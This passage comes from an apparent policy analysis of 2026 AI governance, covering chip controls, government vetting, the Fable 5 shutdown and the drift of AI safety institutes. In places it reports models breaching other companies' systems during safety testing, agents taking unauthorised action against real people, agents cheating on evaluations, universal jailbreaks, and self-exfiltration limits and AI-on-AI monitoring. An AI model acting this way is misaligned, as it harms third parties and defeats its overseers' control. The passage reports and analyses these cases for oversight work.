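Anthropic does better on the later tests. It asked for a much weaker SB 1047, but then supported three state measures, each stricter than the last. It also opposed both the liability shield and preempting state laws without replacing them. Supporting strict rules may help Anthropic sell itself as the careful developer, and the rules may be cheaper for it to follow than for its competitors, but neither motive would make the rules less useful.

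Motive also matters less than what would have happened without the company's support. In the earlier example of a weak law worth 30 units of protection and a strict one worth 100, backing the weak law did harm only if the strict one had more than a 30% chance of passing. SB 1047 reached the governor's desk, so its chances were well above zero, and helping to defeat it may have done harm. When SB 53 came up, the likely alternative was no law, so Anthropic's endorsement probably helped. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the stricter rule had passed one chamber and was before a conference committee when OpenAI proposed the milder one.

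### How to count company staff

The same company policy team may help draft a reporting rule and lobby against liability. Many accounts of AI policy treat company lobbyists either as experts working on safety or as opponents of it, and neither approach gives a sensible count of the people working on safety.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies employ 400 policy staff who spend a tenth of their time on frontier rules, equivalent to 40 full-time people. Of these, 25 work in favor of published frameworks and incident reports, and 15 work against liability and strict audits. Subtracting the 15 from the 25 adds a net 10 people to the 300 who work directly on catastrophic risk. If the value of an added person is inversely proportional to total effort, one more direct worker is then worth 3% less. Now suppose that 60 of the 300 work on frameworks and reports and another 60 on liability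 and audits. Company staff raise effective effort on frameworks and reports from 60 to 85, so an added person there is worth 29% less. An added person on liability and audits is worth a third more, because company opposition reduces effective effort there from 60 to 45.

That last figure is probably too optimistic. The rule counts a lobbyist against a bill as one fewer advocate, but opposition also makes anyone who joins less likely to succeed. Liability may therefore be more neglected than a headcount suggests, but also harder to make progress on. Advocates can reduce this difficulty by choosing measures on which the companies disagree. For example, Massachusetts legislators could answer OpenAI's objection to evaluations every four months by pointing out that one of its main competitors supports them.

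Frameworks and incident reports need the least extra help, since most large developers accept them and three states require them. Someone still needs to assess whether the frameworks are any good, and a company is badly placed to judge its own. Government power to halt a model needs the most help. Anthropic's 2024 letter accepted it only for imminent catastrophes, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced had a similar limit. If Congress takes up Trahan's broader version, advocates should not expect much help from company policy teams.

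## National-security tools as partial substitutes

American officials had already shown in June 2026 that they could halt a model without waiting for Congress. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

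The department apparently relied on its power over exports, which Congress did not design for withdrawing AI models from use. National-security officials have three main tools that might also help prevent a catastrophe: limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protection of model weights against theft, and government vetting of models before release. Where these tools work, specialists in catastrophic risk have less left to do.

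### Chips and chipmaking equipment

Export controls limit a rival's access to computing power. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and factories in Taiwan make them with equipment that only a few firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan can supply. Governments can refuse export licences to the chip designers, the factories and the equipment makers.

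The Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Under rules from October 2023, a chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for sale to China. Other rules cover the machines that make advanced chips, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have adopted their own controls.

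The policy has changed direction several times. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world. In December 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China (discussed on a Lawfare podcast that month). The H200 has the same score as the H100, more than three times the licensing threshold. In January 2026 the department replaced its presumption of denial for chips at about that level with case-by-case review.

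Some members of Congress had tried to tighten the rules through the annual defence bill. Their proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators left it out of the fiscal 2026 bill, which became law in December 2025, but the law did give the Treasury a firmer basis for restricting American investment in Chinese AI companies.

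Chip controls reduce the number of organisations that can train a frontier model, which leaves fewer developers to watch. They do not affect how carefully the remaining developers behave.

The department can also act against a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials may privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department uses these "is-informed" letters fairly often for chip sales to China. The order to Anthropic most likely rested on the same law, according to the article, though its breadth had no precedent.

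### Protecting weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the trained model without paying for the training and can strip its safeguards. Chip controls probably make theft more attractive, because a rival without enough chips to train a model may still have enough to run a stolen one.

Developers protect weights mostly by ordinary means, such as keeping few copies, encrypting them, restricting which employees can reach them and limiting how fast data can leave the building. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the developer caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them at one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy them, which gives security staff time to notice. The cap slows a model copying itself out as much as it slows a spy, so weight protection is the security tool that helps most with loss of control. But a model can still do damage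 without copying itself, using whatever access its developer has given it.

American developers largely set their own security standards. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights, but sets no minimum. The fiscal 2026 defence law told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys, but these apply only to its suppliers. VandeHei's Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) points out that the laboratories still "police themselves".

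### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, and this persuaded the administration to act. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the order was delayed for weeks by disputes over how restrictive and compulsory the programme should be.

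Much of the order concerns defence. It created a clearinghouse, run with industry, to find software flaws and distribute patches, and told officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The vetting provisions are in the third section of the text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. They gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the following process:

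1. The agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask whether a model still in development crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
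4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly authorises no compulsory licence or preclearance. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

Vetting of this kind protects people by giving defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the model, so a delay that nobody uses to fix anything protects them very little. Suppose a model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and the trusted partners can fix 20 a day. If the model is released after 30 days, they will have fixed 600, and attackers can exploit only the other 400.

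The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was a poor hacker would not count as covered. In May, companies made separate agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre that, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, also cover biosecurity and autonomous capabilities. But the centre has no authority to restrict a model, whatever it finds.

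VandeHei defends having the NSA make the decision, arguing that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the strongest models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* favours the testing centre because a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent, but acknowledges that the centre is underfunded.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

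Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department bypassed the voluntary process and sent its letter to Anthropic. According to the Atlantic Council, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. A White House official told Politico that the letter was a last resort after hours of "begging". Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter.

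The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

The administration treated OpenAI more gently. In late June two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the request was a response to the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not a general change of policy.

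OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 for a month before releasing it to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a memo quoted by Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* relays a report that officials cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. The restriction therefore lasted about 12 days.

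OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. It also reports that GPT-5.6 did not reach the "critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

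OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks it was voluntary "in name only", since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the system a form of involuntary preapproval. Both are probably right, because a company that expects an export-control letter if it refuses a request has little choice, even though the order gives officials no power to compel it.

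### The unpublished framework and the task force

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary process in early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it would not be made public. It was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. Smaller laboratories have also complained, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays critics' warning that officials may be quietly deciding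 who gets a head start.

Several senators wrote to the administration over the summer to ask for details. On 13 October Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, sent a letter with broader requests. According to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, they want new safety standards, a wider range of independent testers, and federal tests for biological and chemical threats, escape from test environments and other rule-breaking by autonomous systems. If the administration agreed, its vetting would cover far more catastrophic risks than it does under the June order.

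Since August the administration has moved a little in that direction. On 29 September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

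The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of the task force's leaders will build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk, which will cover "model control and accountability" as well as cyber and biological risks. Its leaders warned companies against late notification, which they said they would not tolerate, but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

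### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) relays in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. VandeHei reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken commonly used encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

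Reports differ on whether all three companies complied. Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026) relays a Reuters report that they all paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. The agency is also considering security clearances for researchers who do sensitive code-breaking work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look at any significant findings. OpenAI and Anthropic are speeding up their own move to newer encryption standards, according to Abdullahi's *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (2026).

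If Reuters is right, three competitors stopped a dangerous line of research at the request of a government that opposes AI regulation. Specialists in catastrophic risk have wanted that kind of restraint for years. Companies may also be legally safer acting on an agency's request than agreeing among themselves, which September's antitrust suit made riskier.

But the NSA both protects and breaks codes, so it has reason to want this research to succeed in private. A small team that coordinates with the agency and gives it a first look at results could slow the research down or move it into the government. The NSA is also unusually well suited to this danger because it has specialised in codes since its founding, whereas no agency has comparable expertise in AI systems that evade their developers.

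### What each tool covers

The table rates each tool on the assumption that it works as its designers intended. It bases the rating for vetting on the published order, since the August framework may differ. "Full" means the tool addresses the main ways a harm could happen, and "adverse" means it may make the risk worse.

| Risk | Chip export controls | Protection of weights | Vetting under Order 14409 | Limits on cryptography research |
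|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Partial: slow rival states' hacking models, but not attackers who use American ones | Partial: stops attackers running a copy without safeguards | Partial: tests hacking ability and gives defenders a head start, if developers take part | Partial: covers code-breaking only |
| Biological misuse | Partial: slow foreign models that may lack safeguards | Partial: a stolen copy would answer questions that safeguards now block | None: the benchmark measures only hacking | None: a different danger |
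| Theft | Partial: limit how widely a thief can run a stolen model, but make stealing one more attractive | Full: this is its purpose, though developers set their own standard | None: secures only the access that the government receives | Partial: fewer people hold findings worth stealing |
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | None: American laboratories can still buy chips | Partial: makes it harder for a model to copy itself out | None: looks at hacking ability, not at how a model behaves in internal use | None: other research continues |
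| Racing between states | Partial or adverse: depends on whether the leader uses its lead to be careful | Partial: a leader can slow down without a rival stealing its work | None: delays release, not training | Possibly adverse: rivals learn that such work succeeds |
| Concentration of power | Adverse: keep frontier models within a few countries | Adverse: keeps them within a few companies | Adverse: officials decide in private who gets the best models | Adverse: one agency sees code-breaking results first |

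Theft is the only risk that any of the four tools fully covers. All four may worsen concentration of power because they work by keeping a capability in fewer hands.

The ratings matter for the value of extra work on each risk. In the earlier example, security staff contributed 200 units of effort to preventing catastrophe. Suppose 160 of these go to cyber misuse, 30 to biological misuse and 10 to loss of control, and that a separate contest between governments cancels 15 units of work against racing. Suppose also that 300 direct workers are split evenly among the four risks, 75 on each. On the same rule of thumb as before, the value of an added person changes as follows:

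| Risk | Effort without security staff | Effort with them | Change in value of an added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 75 | 235 | −68% |
| Biological misuse | 75 | 105 | −29% |
| Loss of control | 75 | 85 | −12% |
| Racing between states | 75 | 60 | +25% |

The numbers are invented, but their order is probably right. Specialists on catastrophic cyberattacks have the most reason to consider another subject, while specialists on loss of control have little, because security agencies do so little work on that risk.

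### The case for substitution

The White House's June fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* claims credit for eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and promises no mandatory licensing. Yet in the same month the administration forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay its newest one. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, most out of public view, in what amounts to "a secret regulatory regime". State legislators had not obtained anything comparable, even in SB 53.

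GPT-5.6 is good evidence because it is fairly clear what would have happened without the government's request. OpenAI had judged the model acceptable under its own framework, and Altman said it had planned an open launch, so the public would have had the model on 26 June. The government therefore caused the delay, and no law on catastrophic risk prompted it to do so.

It is much less clear how much protection the delay provided. Twelve days is a short head start for defenders, and according to OpenAI the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. The Fable 5 shutdown may have done more harm than good, because it took the model away from defenders too, and if Anthropic was right about the flaws, attackers could find them with other models. The government may have had better evidence than it disclosed, but outsiders cannot check.

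### Discretion and secrecy

There is good reason to keep a hacking benchmark secret, because publishing it would show attackers which techniques officials fear and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But the Atlantic Council distinguishes technical details, some of which may need to stay classified, from the criteria that expose a company to restrictions. If those criteria are secret, companies can't plan for them and legislators can't judge whether the threshold is too high.

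Discretion also means that protection can disappear without notice. The administration allowed exports of the H200 to China eight months after restricting a weaker Nvidia chip, and a future president can revoke Executive Order 14409 with a signature. On a Lawfare podcast, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority for compulsory vetting. A company that challenged such vetting in court might win. Advocates would therefore be unwise to treat the current system as a replacement for a statutory power to halt models.

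Favouritism is another danger. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to the best models before an election. This is hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Just Security notes that some observers suspected the administration of singling Anthropic out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could begin by asking for safety information and later demand control over what models may say. Catastrophe specialists who support the present system would have to accept these risks in exchange for a power that may not cover the dangers that worry them most.

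### Adversaries outside, models inside

Security officials ask what a hostile person could do with a model, so the vetting order provides for tests of hacking ability shortly before outsiders get access. For loss of control, the important period starts earlier, when staff train a model, test it and use it to write code.

The incidents of 2026 show how much can happen in that period. By August, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had breached other companies' systems during safety testing. Cantwell and Rounds cite revelations that OpenAI's staff may have missed hundreds of incidents, and possibly "tens of thousands", over months. A review in the 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent any of these. It might also have missed the problem, since a hacking benchmark doesn't measure whether a model will attack unprompted.

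Outside testers are better placed to answer the question but depend on the companies. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in September that, at OpenAI's invitation, METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and that non-disclosure agreements limit what its researchers may say. Painter also said that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants compulsory incident reports, power to investigate and information about how companies use their models internally. The task force's reporting system could supply part of this, but only if companies detect the incidents and choose to report them.

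### Staying ahead and speeding up

The executive order's stated aims include "global AI dominance", and chip controls exist partly to protect an American lead. A lead reduces catastrophic risk only if the leader uses some of it to be more cautious. Suppose chip controls lengthen an American lead from six months to nine. Developers could use the extra three months for testing without falling behind. If they build the next model sooner instead, the controls have not improved safety, and China has a stronger reason to develop its own chips and steal model weights.

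Security officials also face pressure not to restrict models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could slow innovation and let Chinese rivals win. An official who cares most about staying ahead will therefore keep reviews short and be especially reluctant to hold back a model for months over a danger that no adversary has yet exploited. This may be one reason GPT-5.6 was cleared so quickly.

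Contacts with China could reduce the pressure, and they increased in the autumn of 2026. After a September summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that both countries should keep AI "always under human control".

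Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. None of this yet limits what either country builds. The incident channel is the most useful result so far, because a government that can explain an accident quickly is less likely to have it mistaken for an attack.

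### Whether the capacity can serve other ends

Defenders of the security tools can reply that what governments build rarely ends up serving its original purpose. The NSA now has staff who test unreleased frontier models, and companies have grown used to handing them over. The order lets developers consult the government about models still "under development", so officials could extend reviews to internal use without starting again. A reporting system for hacks and jailbreaks could also take reports of models that deceive their developers. On this view, the security agencies' work complements specialist work on catastrophic risk as well as substituting for it, because a specialist who designs a good test for loss of control can contribute more if an agency already has the access to run it.

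This is plausible, and the task force's planned report on model control gives specialists an early opportunity to contribute. But some of the capacity will not transfer easily. Most researchers studying deceptive or uncontrollable models work at companies, universities and small non-profits, and can't examine a classified benchmark or point out what it misses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that AI's outputs need to be supported by verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions, and evidence that outsiders cannot see does little to meet that standard.

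Legal safeguards will also affect which dangers officials can use the power against. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before officials could suspend a widely used model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. These are sensible limits for a case like Fable 5. But if Congress applied the same test to loss of control, officials would have to wait until a model was already doing damage. The FRONTIER Act would let them act earlier, and Trahan's planned revision would let them act earlier still.

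## Government AI safety institutes and mission drift

The officials best placed to write tests for loss of control work at the AI safety institutes that several governments set up from late 2023, outside the security agencies. Of all the groups in the wider field, these officials are the most likely to substitute for catastrophe specialists. But governments have since renamed the best-known institutes and changed what some of them do.

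Mission drift is a lasting shift of an institution's mandate, work, output or independence away from its founding purpose. Outsiders can check four signs of it separately:

- The mandate is what ministers or legislators have told the institute to do.
- The research programme is what staff actually work on, which can change while the mandate stays the same.
- Publication is how much of the work outsiders can read.
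- Independence is how freely staff can reach and report a finding that the government or a large company would dislike.

Renaming an institute is weak evidence that its mission has drifted, although name changes attract most of the press coverage. Drift can also help with catastrophic risk. If an institute founded to study every harm from AI narrows its work to pathogens and hacking, its mission has drifted, but more of its work now helps prevent mass deaths.

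### The American centre's mandate

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used as cover for "censorship and regulations". Congress had never written the institute into law, so Lutnick could rename it with just an announcement. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed "more or less the same".

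The centre got its third name because of an executive order, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026, that made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI. By 12 October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a separate decision about the centre. Other departments made similar changes. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the State Department extended the term even to job titles.

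The 2025 change mattered more. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre must evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three examples are forms of misuse. The mandate also covers "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in American adversaries' systems. Neither description would cover an American company's model that deceived its own developer.

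The centre must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. These duties have little to do with safety, and an office that represents an industry abroad has a reason to avoid embarrassing it at home, so the mandate has drifted.

However, the word "demonstrable" is open to interpretation. In 2025 it probably excluded loss of control, which was then mostly a matter of theory and laboratory tests. In the summer of 2026, models broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, so officials could now include loss of control under the same wording.

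### What the centre tests and what it publishes

CAISI's research programme has narrowed less than its mandate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in mid-2026 that staff were still testing frontier models, as they had under President Biden. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with their developers' intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since the Biden years. In May 2026 it also announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which reportedly cover biosecurity and autonomous capabilities as well as hacking.

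Its first benchmark with the data company Scale AI, *DualChem*, concerns misuse and consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered.

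The centre's other recent work also bears on loss of control. It has written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations and published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. A draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model, is open for comment until 22 February 2027 (NIST).

The centre's public reporting has changed much more. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the centre already did.

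ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, given the benchmark and the guidance. The centre also published at least two model evaluations in July, after the pause began. One covered GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The other, run jointly with its British counterpart, covered the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In late 2024 the two institutes had published tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the pause seems to have mainly affected evaluations of American models.

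Officials can defend this, like the secret benchmark, by arguing that details of a model's hacking could help attackers. But that argument applies at least as strongly to Kimi K3, because anyone can download its weights and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks in the joint tests. A simpler explanation is that findings about Chinese models support the administration's existing policy, while findings about American models might force it to act.

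The centre's defenders in Congress also stressed China. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration on 26 June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", and praised its work comparing Chinese models with American ones. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that the centre no longer reported on propaganda in Chinese models, although this was one of its tasks under the administration's own AI Action Plan. The only reference in either letter to a model escaping its developers' control is Khanna's, and it concerns a Chinese model. Members of Congress who defend the centre on these grounds may not object much if it stops looking for loss of control at American companies.

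The secrecy also covers the testing arrangements. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. The administration also refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

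### Who runs the centre, and on what budget

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). NIST's director has since also run the centre.

The White House has meanwhile become more involved in the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that in April Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had been informally asked to report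 to a White House office.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being nearer the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Fable 5 shutdown gives some support to the second view. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before the Commerce Department's order, and that Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, but that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. The centre's independence does little to protect the public if officials don't consult it. But one of the men now supervising the centre ordered it to stop publishing, so if it gains influence, it will probably publish fewer findings.

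Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because the centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, while the Associated Press puts the American allocation at one-eighth of the British budget. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, which fits the £66 million a year that the British institute has cited. A House bill that would write the centre into law would raise its funding to only $20 million.

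### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its early plans covered weapons and hacking, loss of control, and AI's effects on society, including bias. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study crimes such as fraud and the making of child abuse images.

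The institute stopped working on a present harm that equality regulators deal with, but it took on others that the police deal with, including fraud, and continued its work on catastrophe. So it did not simply replace present harms with catastrophic ones.

If anything, the work on loss of control grew. The tests described earlier, of whether models could copy themselves and keep running, came out after the name change. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which began with about £15 million to fund outside research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. It also released ControlArena, a free tool for experiments on containing models that may be working against their operators.

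Its misuse research is larger. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute (UK AISI) found dozens of weaknesses in biological safeguards, including new "universal" jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals on almost any request. With the security company Gray Swan, it found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarized two years of results for the public.

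American companies rely on the British institute's work. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The American centre may have found problems and reported them privately, but outsiders can't tell.

The institute also publishes its own failures. In August 2026 it disclosed that, during a routine hacking test, agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) identifies the models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's and reports that the institute changed its test procedures. The institute concluded that harm can occur without anyone deliberately misusing a model. It would have been less likely to reach that conclusion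 if its security mandate had led it to see only hostile people as a danger.

The British institute is hardly independent of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Transformer presents these links as a source of influence. They also mean that the institute's openness depends on ministers who value it. Kyle changed the mandate with an announcement, and a successor could change the work on loss of control the same way.

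### The EU AI Office and the international network

The EU's AI Office, which the European Commission created in 2024, is harder to redirect because the AI Act sets its main task, supervising general-purpose models. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce its rules for these models from 2 August 2026, with powers to demand information, test a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the American nor the British institute has any power of this kind.

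The Office's safety work also covers loss of control. Under the code of practice, companies with the most capable models must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In 2025 the Office sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help, part of it on loss of control. That is little money for learning to test models whose developers spend billions, and the Office will probably depend on contractors and the companies' own evidence for some time.

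Legislation protects the mandate but does less to ensure that the Office will use it. The Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington and wants European companies to adopt AI. Many of its more than 125 staff work on innovation or on other parts of the Act. It has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it will order a company to do something expensive.

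Ten members, including the EU but not China, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Around the end of 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the American and British institutes had already done.

The new name describes what the network does. It has published practices and open questions on evaluating models, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work (UK AISI). Agreed measurement methods could strongly complement a future treaty, because governments could not enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities if each measured them differently. But the methods do not limit those capabilities by themselves. The network can also do little to curb racing, since a member that finds a rival's model dangerous can only say so.

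### Whether the security focus helped

The best argument for dropping work on present harms is that courts and regulators already deal with many of them, while few public bodies can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If an institute moved 30 of its 200 staff from bias to weapons and loss of control, it would add 30 person-years of work on catastrophic risk each year.

The change may also have saved the American institute. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI but kept the institute, and his administration already liked the words "security" and "innovation". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the institute's survival as a sign of bipartisan support. Nobody can know whether an "AI Safety Institute" would have lasted, but an administration that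 dismissed a director partly for having worked at Anthropic might well have closed it.

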